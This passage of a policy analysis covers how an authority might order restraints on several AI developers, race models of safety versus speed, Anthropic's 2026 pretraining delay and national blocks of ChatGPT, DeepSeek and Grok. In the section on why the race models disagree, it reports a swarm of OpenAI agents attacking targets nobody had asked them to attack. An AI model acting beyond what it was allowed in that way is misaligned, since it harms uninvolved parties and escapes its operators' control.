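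After five months the prioritised half had paid 9.2% more than the other half, or 7.5% more by an estimate less sensitive to a few large payments. The district seized money 533 times in the prioritised half and 531 times in the other. It carried out 95% of the seizures it had promised to the top group, though on average 19 days late. In the usual process, only 31% of ignored formal warnings led to a seizure.

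Part of the theory failed, however. Kapon and colleagues prove that if people know their places in the queue, everyone should settle at once, since each can foresee that those ahead will settle. In Lima, the immediate deadline had a large effect, but people told that they were next, with 12 weeks to pay, barely reacted. People with no deadline, who could infer that they were a low priority, paid slightly less than they would have otherwise. Laboratory subjects rarely reason more than two or three steps ahead. A handful of companies with legal departments might reason further, but an authority would be unwise to count on a threat against the first company to make the fifth settle.

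The method also works less well when targets respond slowly. If people pay a month after a threat, the same enforcement capacity can back three rounds of threats in a quarter. A developer that needs six months to meet a security requirement would occupy the enforcement team throughout, so the team could deal with only two developers a year.

Threatening more actors than the authority can punish may then be worthwhile. In an example from Kapon and colleagues, a city can seize from 20 people every ten days. If it threatens 20 at a time, all of them pay, and 100 pay in 50 days. If it threatens 50 at a time and only 60% pay, 150 pay in the same period, and the city can still seize from all 20 who refuse in each round.

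The best actor to threaten first may be one that does less harm but is more likely to comply. Kapon and colleagues rank people by the expected payment from each, divided by the enforcement capacity each is expected to use. Suppose we replace payment with harm prevented. Company A does 12 units of harm and has a 50% chance of defying the authority, while B does 10 and has a 20% chance, and punishing either takes the same effort. A scores 0.5 × 12 / 0.5 = 12 and B scores 0.8 × 10 / 0.2 = 40, so B comes first. *Costly Sanctions and the Treatment of Frequent Violators in Regulatory Settings* reports supporting evidence from the US Clean Water Act. An additional sanction deters ten times as many violations when regulators direct it at infrequent violators, mainly because regulators rarely have to carry out the threat.

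### All at once, or only if necessary

Removing all the systems at once avoids the problem of order and leaves no survivor to expand, so it is worth some delay to prepare. In the three-system example, waiting a month and then removing all three gives a total loss of 28, slightly less than the 30 for the best sequence. Waiting two months would raise the loss to 56. If the authority can remove two systems at once, it should remove B and C now and A a month later, for a total loss of 8, even though A is the obvious first target.

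But removing everything at once makes a mistake more harmful, because every user loses service at the same time. The authority also learns nothing about how the systems respond to each other, and users may turn to systems outside its reach. To remove three systems at once, an authority must be able to remove all three, but it can threaten three companies when it can punish only one. That threat puts it in the same position as with Al and Bob before the announcement, unless most of the companies are likely to comply anyway.

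Suppose each of three companies has a 20% chance of being unable or unwilling to comply, regardless of what the others do. An authority that can punish only one company a month will face no more than one defiant company 90% of the time, so it can threaten all three together. If each had a 60% chance of defying, the authority would face two or more 65% of the time, and it should start by threatening only one.

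Such threats are conditional restraints, which take effect only if an actor fails to meet a requirement, or last only until it does. They save enforcement capacity and avoid disrupting users of companies that comply. Braithwaite's *Minimally Sufficient Deterrence* (2018) argues for using no more deterrence than necessary, partly because too much can crowd out people's pride in obeying the law. On this view, an authority would begin with persuasion and reserve concentrated enforcement for those who refuse.

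Conditional restraint works only if the authority can check compliance, and a company may pass the test without becoming safer. Even an honest company goes on doing harm until its deadline. If B poses a risk of 10 a month and has six months to comply, the total could reach 60 before the deadline. Immediate removal can therefore still be better when the risk is high and the remaining systems would not expand much.

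### Actors who know they are next

A known order gives later targets time to comply, but also to prepare a defence. The best path in the three-system example leaves A until last. If A could use those two months to move its operations beyond the authority's reach, the total for that path would be 30 plus 8 for every month that A then stayed active. The total for starting with A is 34, so starting with A is better if A would otherwise escape for even one month. The authority may therefore need to start with the system most able to escape, even if that system poses little risk by itself.

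Later targets can also help the first one resist. Obeying costs Al and Bob $20 in total, but if both disobey, they pay only one $15 penalty. If Al takes the penalty, Bob avoids his own $10 cost, so both gain if Bob pays Al between $5 and $10 to disobey. AI companies could do something similar by jointly funding a lawsuit against the first restraint. To deter the group despite such deals, the penalty must exceed the whole group's cost of obeying, which is $20 for two companies and $50 for five.

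Resistance may become harder to stop once it has spread. *On dynamic deterrence in collective protests* (Jehiel and Leduc, 2026) models a protest that people join one after another. The threat of punishment stops deterring them once there is enough safety in numbers, and the government does best to wait while the threat still works. But if protesters can't see how many others have joined, the government may wait longer to keep the numbers unclear, and the movement may grow too large to deter. An authority could make the same error if it delayed its first restraint while several developers built up joint defences.

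People in Lima who expected a later turn showed no sign of organised resistance, though there were thousands of them and they couldn't move their houses. Five AI developers could coordinate much more easily. An authority that plans to remove systems by force therefore has a reason to keep the order secret, especially if the later targets could escape. If it wants compliance instead, it has to announce at least the first target, because a secret threat can't deter anyone.

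### When the risk estimates overlap

The best path in the example beats the next best, which starts with C, by only 2, and the best path starting with A by 4. If A alone posed a risk of 13 instead of 8, starting with A would be best. Real estimates are unlikely to be precise enough to detect such small differences, and an authority that can't separate the candidates on risk has to choose on other grounds.

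One consideration is how easily the authority could undo the restraint. The US government lifted its order against Anthropic after 18 days and the models came back, whereas a company that has lost its staff and customers may never recover. It is also safer to learn from a restraint that can be reversed. Suppose removing X would leave a risk of either 10 or 18 a month, with equal chance, while removing Y would leave 14 for certain. If the authority can see the result after a month, and can restore X and remove Y instead, then removing X first leads to a total risk over six months of 60 if the monthly risk is 10, and 18 + 5 × 14 = 88 if it is 18, for an average of 74. Removing Y first leads to 84. If the authority could not switch, both choices would average 84. So when a restraint is reversible, the uncertain choice can be the better one.

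The authority should also ask where each system's users would go. Suppose X and Y each have ten million users and cause 10 units of harm a month. If X's users would move to a system that causes 0.3 units a month per million users, removing X prevents 7 units. If Y's users would move to one that causes 0.9, removing Y prevents only 1. Customer surveys, or records of what users did during earlier outages, might show this better than further tests of the systems.

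The authority should also consider how long the second restraint would take. Suppose it could remove either X or Y today by surprise, and each poses 10 units of risk a month. Once warned, X could hold out for one month and Y for six. Removing Y first leaves X running for one month, which adds 10 units of risk, while removing X first leaves Y running for six months, which adds 60. The authority should therefore use the surprise on the system that could hold out longer.

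### Lots and published rules

If none of this separates the candidates, the authority still has to choose one, and the company it restrains first may accuse it of favouritism. That charge is hard to answer when officials use their own judgement, particularly if the government is in a dispute with one of the companies, as the US government was with Anthropic. In Lima's usual process, officials sometimes seized money from people with moderate debts before people with larger ones because they judged those cases more promising. They may have been right, but an outsider could not have distinguished their judgement from bias.

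A lottery among the candidates prevents favouritism in the draw itself and can also produce evidence. Kapon and colleagues gave 200 of the first 400 places in Lima to the highest-ranked taxpayers and filled the other 200 at random from those ranked lower, which gave an early estimate of the threat's effect. With four AI developers, a single draw would provide much less evidence.

If the enforcer tosses a coin and announces the loser before Al and Bob act, both obey. If the enforcer tosses the coin after they act, each faces an even chance of the penalty and both break the rule. Other economists have also argued that publicly announced random crackdowns can work better than spreading enforcement thinly.

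Drawing lots is less accurate than picking the strongest candidate when the evidence favours one system. Suppose the chance of being the best first target is 50% for A, 30% for B and 20% for C. Picking A is right half the time, an equal lottery a third of the time, and a lottery weighted by those chances 38% of the time. An authority should therefore draw lots only among candidates it can't separate. Someone else should check the list, since officials could still favour a company by leaving its system out of the draw or by adding others to lower its chance of being drawn.

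A published rule, such as starting with the system that failed the most safety tests, can push developers to make their systems safer, which drawing lots does not. Lemos and Stein (2010) argue that when enforcers concentrate on the worst violations, violators try not to stand out, and each cuts back as the others do. Among systems that are about equally risky, a small improvement could be enough to escape first place, so every developer has a reason to make one. The rule can also encourage developers to hide failures, which works as well as fixing them unless outsiders run the tests.

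Even if an authority follows a rule, it can be accused of favouritism in choosing that rule. A government that wanted to restrain a particular developer could choose whichever rule selected that developer, such as starting with the largest company, the newest model or the model with the most foreign users. Fixing the rule before anyone knows whom it will select guards against this, but that is difficult when there are only a few well-known developers, because officials can usually guess. The outcome is harder to guess if the rule narrows the choice to systems whose estimated risks are within the margin of error, then selects one by public draw.

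## Does holding back one AI developer help if its rivals carry on?

In the contests considered so far, rivals choose how hard to compete. Developers racing to build a powerful AI system also choose how careful to be, and being careful takes time. Holding one developer back can therefore make its rivals more or less careful, as well as faster or slower. Two models of such races differ on whether having fewer competitors makes a race safer.

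### When only the winner's caution matters

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, there is a disaster, which every team values at 0. A team values its own success at 1 and a rival's at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

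Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, A leads B by 0.2, and enmity is 0.5. If A chose a safety level of 0.6, B could win by going just below 0.4. That would be worth about 0.4 to B, while letting A win would be worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so B would undercut and A would have to cut its own precautions. The undercutting stops when A's level reaches 0.4, because B would then have to go just below 0.2 to win, which is worth no more to B than letting A win. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. In this example the level is 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%.

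Armstrong and colleagues compare races with more and fewer teams, but their formula also shows what removing a particular team would do. With enmity at 0.5, the chances of disaster are:

| Capabilities of A, B and C | Nobody removed | A removed | B removed | C removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00, 0.80, 0.70 | 60% | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| 1.00, 0.90, 0.60 | 80% | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| 1.00, 0.99, 0.98 | 98% | 98% | 96% | 98% |

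Removing the runner-up always helps most, as it did in the all-pay auction, because the leader's lead then grows by the gap between the runner-up and the third team. Removing the leader helps only if that gap is larger than the leader's lead over the runner-up. Removing the third team does nothing. When the three are almost equal, removing any one of them helps little.

The developer in last place affects the risk of disaster if it is much more hostile than the others. Each rival limits the leader's safety level to its distance behind the leader divided by its enmity, and the lowest limit applies. Suppose that, in the first row of the table, B's enmity is 0.2 and C's is 1. B's limit is then 1 and C's is 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70%, and removing C brings it to zero.

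Slowing a team down works in a similar way. If an authority reduces A's capability by 0.1 in the first row, A's lead halves and the chance of disaster rises from 60% to 80%. If it slows B by 0.1 instead, the chance falls to 40%. Restraining the leader shrinks the lead that lets it be careful. But a leader that slows down to take precautions uses that lead for safety, so the effect of a delay depends on what the developer does with the time.

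The risk also depends on what the teams know about their capabilities. Suppose these are drawn at random between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the chance of disaster is 67% with three teams and 50% with two. If every team knows every team's capability, the chance is 75% with three and 67% with two. An authority that published test results showing where each developer stood could therefore make the race more dangerous.

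Removing a team at random backfires in one case. If each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more rivals. With enmity at 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 6, skill counts for much more than haste, and going from three teams to two raises the chance of disaster from 0.9% to 2.1%.

### When the least careful competitor sets the risk

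Polborn's *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025) models a race in which every developer releases its own version of a risky technology and decides how tightly to restrict it. Looser restrictions make a product stronger, but beyond some unknown point they cause a catastrophe for everybody. The chance of catastrophe therefore depends on the loosest restrictions any developer chooses. If there is no catastrophe, the developers compete for a prize in a version of the lottery contest, where looser restrictions raise a developer's chance of winning.

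In equilibrium, all the developers choose the same restrictions, even if some care much more about safety than others. A developer that is stricter than the loosest one loses ground without lowering the risk of catastrophe. A level of restriction lasts only if the most reckless developer, the one that values winning most relative to avoiding catastrophe, doesn't want to go looser. Having no restrictions is always an equilibrium too, because no developer gains by being the only careful one. The figures below are for the safest equilibrium.

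For a risk that rises evenly as restrictions loosen, Polborn gives the chance of catastrophe as 1/(1 + *N*²(1 + *v*/*N*)/((*N* − 1)*dv*)). *N* is the number of developers, and *v* is the value of winning to the most reckless one, measured against a catastrophe loss of 1. The number *d* measures how decisive a small advantage is. When *d* is 3, a developer with a product 10% stronger than its only rival's wins 57% of the time. When *d* is 30, it wins 95% of the time. If *v* is 0.1, the results are:

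| Developers | Chance of catastrophe, *d* = 3 | Chance of catastrophe, *d* = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 41.7% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 39.2% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 32.0% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 21.1% |

A single developer would take no risk, because it has already won. Two developers are the worst case, as long as neither values winning more than it fears catastrophe. With more than two, a slightly stronger product is less likely to beat all the others, while a catastrophe is just as bad for the developer that causes it.

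Suppose *d* is 30, A values winning at 0.1, and B and C value it at 0.02. The chance of catastrophe is 39%. Removing A lowers it to 13%, but removing B or C raises it to 42%, since A remains and has fewer rivals. The benefit of removing A depends on how much more careful the others are. If B valued winning at 0.09, removing A would leave the chance at 39%, because B would then be the most reckless developer and having one fewer competitor would cancel the benefit of B's slightly greater caution.

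Imposing strict restrictions on one developer but not its rivals has much the same effect as removing it from the competition. Its weaker product competes less well, and its rivals determine the level of risk.

### Why the models disagree

The disagreement comes from whether a careless developer bears the added risk if it loses. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team's shortcuts matter only if it wins. When nobody knows the teams' capabilities, taking slightly fewer precautions raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. But a team with more rivals is less likely to win, and so less likely to bear the added risk, which makes shortcuts more attractive. In Polborn's model, the developer with the loosest restrictions bears the added risk whether it wins or not.

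Armstrong and colleagues' assumption suits a race to build a system so powerful that its owner, or the system itself, ends the competition. Polborn's assumption suits the years before that, when several companies run dangerous systems at once. Evidence from 2026 fits this earlier period. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a swarm of OpenAI agents attacking targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei adds that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at his own company, Anthropic, so the harmful behavior did not depend on any company first winning the race.

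In both models, removing one of several comparably matched rivals changes the danger very little, whether it is one of three near-equal teams or the most reckless of several similar developers. Neither model includes the time that a delay might give researchers to make AI safer.

### Two states and a moratorium

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models when a state would choose to hold back on superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human performance at almost all economically important work. In the model, two states each choose to race or pause. A state that pauses takes full precautions and can still win. A state that races is faster, but if it wins, there is a 15% chance that it loses control of the system, which harms both sides. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing to a safe rival is worth 0 if the winner takes everything.

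The result depends on the cost of losing control, measured in units of a safe win. Each state has one threshold above which it will pause if the other does, and another above which it will pause even if the other races. The formulas in the paper's appendix give these thresholds for a winner-takes-all race with little technological uncertainty:

| Frontrunner's lead | State | Pauses if the other pauses | Pauses even if the other races |
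|---|---|---|---|
| None | Either | Cost above 1.6 | Cost above 8.9 |
| 0.2 | Frontrunner | Always | Cost above 1.4 |
| 0.2 | Laggard | Cost above 3.6 | Cost above 16.4 |

A lead of 0.2 gives the frontrunner an 88% chance of winning if both states make the same choice.

When the states are equal and the cost is between 1.6 and 8.9, there are two equilibria, one in which both race and one in which both pause. If one state could convince the other that it had paused, the other would do best to pause too. Below 1.6, both race, and a state that held back alone would give its rival an advantage.

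When one state is ahead, restraining the frontrunner and restraining the laggard have different effects. Suppose the cost is 2. The frontrunner pauses voluntarily because it is likely to win anyway, while the laggard races to catch up. Restraining the frontrunner would therefore change nothing. The laggard would still have a 38% chance of winning, so the chance of catastrophe would be about 6%. Restraining the laggard would mean that both states paused, which would eliminate the risk. The laggard follows a pause by the frontrunner only if the cost is above 3.6.

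Restraint is easier when winning matters less or the technology is less certain. If the loser keeps 30% of the value of winning, the thresholds for equal states fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling the uncertainty instead, with the winner still taking everything, lowers them to 0.8 and 2.2. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments and the public are coming to see losing control as worse, which would bring a moratorium closer. Most of their evidence is open letters, polls and summits from 2023 to 2025, which are better evidence of concern than of what a government would give up. The model also has only two states making a single choice, and Roussel and colleagues expect that adding more states would make a pause harder to sustain.

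### Anthropic's six-week delay

In a real test of one developer's restraint, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November 2026 that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long, expensive first stage, in which a model learns its general abilities from a huge body of data. Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment with its developers' aims and the protection of its weights, the files a thief would need to copy it. He said no incident had prompted the delay. It could last longer if the company isn't satisfied by January, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

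StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes Amodei calling a six-week delay very substantial. By his figures, the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If "a few months" means three, the delay would use up nearly half of that lead.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group that models AI progress, expect a much smaller effect. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in the group's model, postponing one training run by 42 days delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or about 6% as long, though the group thinks this is slightly too low. The calculation assumes that Anthropic's research and development continue during the delay, and this work can presumably improve the run when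 it starts. Amodei acknowledges that smaller-scale research is continuing and will make up some of the delay, but by no means all of it, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

Anthropic also said that, as an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help build more capable ones. The AI Futures Project estimates that, if this rule applied throughout the period when AI is automating AI research, it would delay full automation of that research by a median of about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which the group expects would delay the first milestone by about 2 months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months. That estimate generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Unlike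 a single postponement, a waiting period applies again to each new model, so the delays add up.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the AI Futures Project's forecasting model separately and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. They explain that research continues during the wait with the best AI system already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Both calculations use the same forecasting model, so their agreement doesn't show that the model is right.

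These estimates mostly concern how much a delay slows the developer that observes it. Rivals also limit the gain, because delaying the leading company postpones a dangerous capability by at most that company's lead over the next, unless the next slows down too. Suppose A will reach such a capability in 12 months, B in 13 and C in 18. If a delay actually sets A back six weeks, B gets there first, at 13 months, so the gain is one month. Stopping A for a year would also gain one month. Delaying both A and B by six weeks would gain the full six weeks.

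### Do the rivals fill the gap?

Companies have strong reasons to carry on. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter saying that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, which reproduces the text. A company that holds back can lose customers, investors and researchers to a rival that releases a better model first, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026).

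Anthropic's experience is some evidence for this reading. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Amodei as saying that by holding its Mythos model back from February to June 2026, the company probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". That suggests rivals narrowed the gap while Anthropic waited, though this is the company's own estimate, and it has a reason to stress how much it lost by waiting.

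However, OpenAI also paused its biggest training run for a few weeks in autumn 2026 to tighten security and run more safety tests, because its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking. According to the 80,000 Hours account, outside testers could not tell whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Each company had its own reasons to pause, so the pauses do not show that one firm's restraint led to the other's.

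Followers may also slow down because they rely on the leader. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* describes how Chinese developers train on the outputs of US models (distillation) and copy methods that others have already paid to discover. Chinese models are about 6 to 7 months behind, and ChinaTalk estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind without this help. If US companies held each new model for an extra six months before release, Chinese developers would have to wait about six months longer to learn from it, so the gap might hardly change.

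This effect is an example of strategic complements, described in an earlier section, and it can make restraint much more useful. In the example of A, B and C, suppose B relies on A enough to lose half as much time as A does. A would then arrive at 13.5 months and B at 13.75, so the world would gain the full six weeks.

But ChinaTalk's argument is about all US developers slowing down. If only Anthropic holds back, followers can learn from OpenAI's releases instead. US companies are also making distillation harder, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests its measures cut the data that copiers collect by 90 to 99%. If that lasts, Chinese developers will fall further behind, but they will also have less to lose from a US slowdown.

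### The race to the top

Amodei has long argued that a careful company can lead its rivals to become more careful, which he calls the "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Rivals can adopt safety methods that Anthropic publishes. Anthropic's responsible practices also attract talented people, which pushes other companies to match those practices. Amodei describes asking recruits who chose Anthropic because of a particular practice to explain this to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have the same effect.

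The events of autumn 2026 partly support him. In September, Amodei published an essay committing Anthropic to give independent evaluators roughly the access employees have, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind then voiced support. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that OpenAI made the same commitment. The newsletter thezvi calls this an excellent commitment from both companies, but says neither has given evaluators the full access it promised, partly because both have trade secrets to protect.

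Rivals have been slower to copy restraint that slows them down. Hours after Amodei announced the delay, OpenAI's leaders responded with a proposal for flexible future limits on how far AI could surpass humans, not with a matching pause. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already suggested common limits on how well models may predict text until researchers can better understand and monitor them. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) support such limits in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, but think other measures would work better, partly because developers could game the measurement.

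Amodei admits a tension in Anthropic's strategy of setting an example for its rivals. A company can do more to raise others' standards when it leads, but leading also speeds up the whole field. The thezvi newsletter argues that by racing to superintelligence to set an example, Anthropic draws its rivals into the same race. Amodei agrees that the strategy also works from second place, though less well. A company that believed in it could therefore give up some of its lead and keep part of its influence.

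Whether a company should hold back alone depends on both how likely its rivals are to follow and how much it trusts them. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, Roger Dearnaley gives rough numbers for a company that trusts itself more than its rivals. Suppose there is an 80% chance that things go well if that company develops advanced AI quickly, and a 60% chance if a rival does. Stopping is then a bad bet unless it makes the others slow down. If we add the assumption that things would go well 95% of the time if everyone slowed, stopping alone would be the better choice only if the chance of the others following were above about 57%. If the company thought a rival would do just as well, stopping might not reduce the chance of a good outcome, but every company that distrusts the others has a reason to keep going.

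### Safety rules that depend on what rivals do

Frontier developers publish frameworks that list the safeguards they will apply before they release a dangerous model. OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. Anthropic's 2025 policy had a similar exception, and Google DeepMind said in its 2025 framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

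A clause that lets companies lower their safeguards when a rival does can discourage the first breach. Suppose releasing a model without safeguards earns a company 4 a month more than its rivals but loses it 6 through damage to its reputation. If the rivals never respond, the company is 6 better off after three months, so it will release the model. If they match it after a month, it ends up 2 worse off. But the clause also lets the least careful company lower everybody else's standards, much as the most reckless developer does in Polborn's model. A company that expects someone to breach soon has a reason to breach first. Requiring a public announcement weakens both effects because it slows the response.

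These clauses can change which developer an authority should restrain first. Suppose A poses a risk of 12 a month, B 10 and C 8, and C is about to release a model without safeguards. A and B would respond by relaxing theirs, which would raise their risks to 18 and 16. Removing A would leave a total risk of 24, and removing B would leave 26. Removing C before its release would leave 22, so C is the best first target even though it poses the lowest risk itself. If A and B had promised to keep their safeguards regardless, removing A would leave only 18 and would be the best choice.

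A developer could instead promise to slow down only if every rival does. Anthropic once made a pledge of this kind, which Tech Trenches dismissed as one the company would never have to keep, because some rival would always refuse. If five developers each had an independent 90% chance of agreeing, all five would agree only 59% of the time. Such a pledge is easy to make but gives no developer a reason to go first.

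The November delay doesn't depend on what rivals do, so Anthropic did go first. The delay lasts until Anthropic decides that its security and alignment are good enough. Tech Trenches objects that outsiders cannot check either the original date or the new one, though evaluators inside the company could in principle check both. Tech Trenches also points out that the delay affected no product on sale, and that Anthropic had already told investors in October that it was postponing pretraining by more than a month.

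### Rules that bind everyone

Amodei does not think voluntary restraint is enough. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he argues that a single company that fails to comply could endanger the public, so rules for frontier developers should be compulsory, as they are in aviation and medicine. His reasoning matches Polborn's model, in which the loosest restrictions determine the risk for everyone. His proposed law would cover only frontier developers, include the 60-to-90-day waiting period, and let regulators block the training or release of models whose capabilities had outgrown their safeguards.

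Armstrong and colleagues' model leads to the same conclusion by different reasoning. With the earlier capabilities of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.7 for A, B and C, and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 60%. If an authority requires only A to keep a safety level of at least 0.5, B and C can gain on it by going below that level. B then wins with a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 80%, the same as if the authority had removed A. If all three must keep to at least 0.5, B can no longer gain on A by going below that level, so A can keep to 0.7 and still win. The chance of disaster then falls to 30%.

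Slowing the race, as Amodei proposes, also protects the leader's lead, which is why some people distrust the proposal. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition can make AI more dangerous, but notes that Amodei's company is winning the race it wants to slow and asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. This objection is more about who should write the rules than whether there should be any, since Amodei also wants government to have the final say.

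Even a US law would bind only some of the competitors. Donald Trump rejected a slowdown after the September essay, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the US lead over China, and so would probably need an international agreement. ChinaTalk is more hopeful that the US could slow down alone and keep its lead, because much of China's progress depends on American work. The disagreement is partly about how long the slowdown would last, since a few months could fit within the present lead but several years would require Chinese developers to slow down as well.

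## What happens when a government restricts a single AI provider?

Several governments have restricted a single AI provider while comparable products stayed available. These restrictions usually lasted a few weeks and applied in one country. Economists have measured the effects of the earliest, Italy's 2023 block on ChatGPT, but evidence on the later ones comes mostly from news coverage.

### Italy's month without ChatGPT

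On 1 April 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, blocked ChatGPT. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting and storing personal data on a mass scale to train its models. Other chatbots trained on text from the internet were open to the same objection, but ChatGPT already had millions of users. The Garante lifted the block in late April, after OpenAI responded to its concerns.

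*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) tracked more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, in Italy, Austria and France. Among Italian programmers who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of releasing a finished version of some software on a given day fell by about half in the first two working days after the ChatGPT block, then recovered. But programmers make such releases on only about 2% of days, and the study found no clear change in broader measures of their work.

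A year later the same economists replaced that paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which compared over 36,000 programmers in Italy and three other countries and found no significant effect on overall output. Less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to get some work done in the first two working days without ChatGPT, and project owners accepted more of their changes. They may have benefited because they had been losing time on faulty answers they couldn't recognise. The block made little difference to experienced programmers, though they resolved fewer reported problems. *Beyond Code*, a 2025 study of the same block, instead found that programmers' productivity immediately fell by 8.7%. The results differ even on the direction of the effect, so it is hard to say how the block affected programmers'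 productivity.

The evidence that people got round the block is more consistent. Searches for VPNs, which can make a user appear to be in another country, jumped in Italy within days, as did use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location, so some people probably kept using ChatGPT. Others could use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that ran on OpenAI's technology and still worked. Kreitmeir and Raschky say Claude and Google's Bard were also accessible, but they have no data on how many people switched.

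Evasion and switching both reduce the harm that a block prevents. Suppose a chatbot causes 10 units of harm a month before it is blocked. If 30% of its users evade the block, 40% move to a rival that is equally harmful per user and 30% give up, the block prevents 3 units a month. An authority that checked only how much the rival had grown would miss the 3 units from evasion and think the block had prevented 6.

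### DeepSeek and Grok

On 30 January 2025 the Garante barred the two Chinese companies behind the DeepSeek chatbot, which millions of people had downloaded, from processing the data of people in Italy. According to the Garante's public statement *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the companies had replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante received this reply on the day of the ban and judged it wholly insufficient.

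The Garante's order against DeepSeek, *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025*, sets no end date, though it allows for a different decision after the investigation. OpenAI got its block lifted by answering the regulator's concerns, but DeepSeek denies the regulator's authority and so has little reason to do the same. The order also covers only the service that the two DeepSeek companies run. The underlying model is open-source, as D'Ottavio notes in *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation*, so other companies could run copies of it. Nobody seems to have published figures on where DeepSeek's Italian users went.

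A year later Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, because people were using it to make sexualised images of real women and children. Grok was an obvious target because it was free to use on X, Musk's social network, and its image generator had a mode for adult content. According to the Associated Press' *Malaysia and Indonesia Become the First Countries to Block Musk's Grok* (2026), Malaysia's regulator had already sent notices demanding stronger safeguards, but the companies' replies relied mainly on users to report abuse. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia a day later.

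The blocks lasted about three weeks at most. Sowa's *Kolejny kraj wycofuje się z zakazu dla Groka* reports that the Philippines agreed to restore access after Grok's developer, xAI, promised to stop the tool from manipulating images, and that Malaysia did so after X added safeguards. Indonesia asked for a written commitment and kept the option of blocking Grok again, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Indonesia says it will restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot* (2026). These conditional restraints got concessions quickly, but xAI had offered the Philippines a version modified for the local market, which would not protect people elsewhere. News coverage gave no figures on whether the people making abusive images moved to other tools.

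The US order against Anthropic's Fable 5, described earlier, is the only one of these cases in which reporters saw customers rush to rivals. One reason may be that Anthropic switched the model off everywhere, so customers couldn't reach it through a VPN. When one country blocks a service that still runs abroad, getting around the block is often easier than switching, so rivals may gain less.

### A handicap on Chinese developers

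The US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 limits Chinese companies' access to computing power but lets them keep operating. US law already barred these companies from importing the best Nvidia chips, so many of them rented the chips in data centres abroad, especially in South-East Asia. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), supplying a Chinese company with more of this computing power than the equivalent of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips now requires a US licence, wherever the data centre is. The limit applies to linked data centres as a group, so a company can't avoid it by spreading one large training run over several sites.

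Like the simulated arms embargo in the Congo, the rule raises the target's costs but leaves it in the contest. The size of the increase depends on where each developer gets its computing power. A consultant quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) says that Alibaba and Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, rely more heavily than others on overseas data centres.

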